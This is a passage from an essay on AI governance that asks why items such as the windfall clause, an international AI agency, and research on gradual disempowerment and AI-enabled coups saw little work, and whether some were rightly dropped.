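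The windfall clause is the difficult case because it had a formula in 2019, yet five years passed before the Windfall Trust became even a separate organization. A lack of money may explain the delay, since Coefficient Giving's governance funding call did not cover redistribution. But the call did cover international governance, so the donor's priorities cannot explain the lack of work on an international agency. With only seven cases, a combination of two or three explanations will fit almost any pattern, so this combination should be tested on agenda items that were not used to develop it.

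If the OpenAI Foundation hires a team to design windfall mechanisms and companies still decline to sign anything, the cost of adoption will look like the main obstacle. If companies do sign, the windfall clause mainly lacked staff and publicity.

### Were some items rightly dropped?

Any agenda that lists everything will include some ideas that should be dropped. The case for dropping one is strongest for the windfall clause, which has already led to better proposals and doesn't need a programme of its own. People who wanted the same result examined the clause, found that companies could evade it, and turned to taxes, public shareholdings and dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues had presented it as a way to stimulate debate and said that taxation might be preferable overall.

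One argument against building an international agency with strong powers is that it would give a tyrant another institution to capture, and no one has shown how to guarantee that this couldn't happen. The argument doesn't apply to the weaker proposed model, which would only set standards.

Critics of gradual disempowerment question the scenario itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption needs defending, because chip factories, power grids and laboratories depend on working states and paying customers. If those decay, AI progress may slow before people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that nothing has to decay, since the state in their final scenario is still capable and efficient but no longer serves its citizens. The disagreement is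 a reason to specify the scenario better, which a small programme would do.

A research center is arguably the wrong place to produce positive visions. OpenAI wrote in its grant announcement that technology companies alone should not decide how to share AI's benefits, and the same applies to a dozen researchers in Oxford. People usually work out what future they want through elections and public argument. Researchers could still describe the options and their drawbacks, which is closer to what the Windfall Trust does than to what Dafoe had in mind.

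The case for dropping research on AI-enabled coups is much weaker. Nobody has shown that the risk is small, and a study would have to examine, among other bodies, the governments that have not taken up the topic.

A proposal can also be useful without a permanent institutional home. Yelizarova notes that many welfare systems came out of crises, as did the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and she thinks the outcome of the next crisis will depend on whether someone has already drafted a proposal. This applies Kingdon's account of policy windows to AI. The windfall clause could be used in this way, since a minister could quickly turn its table of percentages into a tax. Work on gradual disempowerment is not ready for such use, because Kulveit and colleagues have not yet found the measurements a minister would need to decide when to act.
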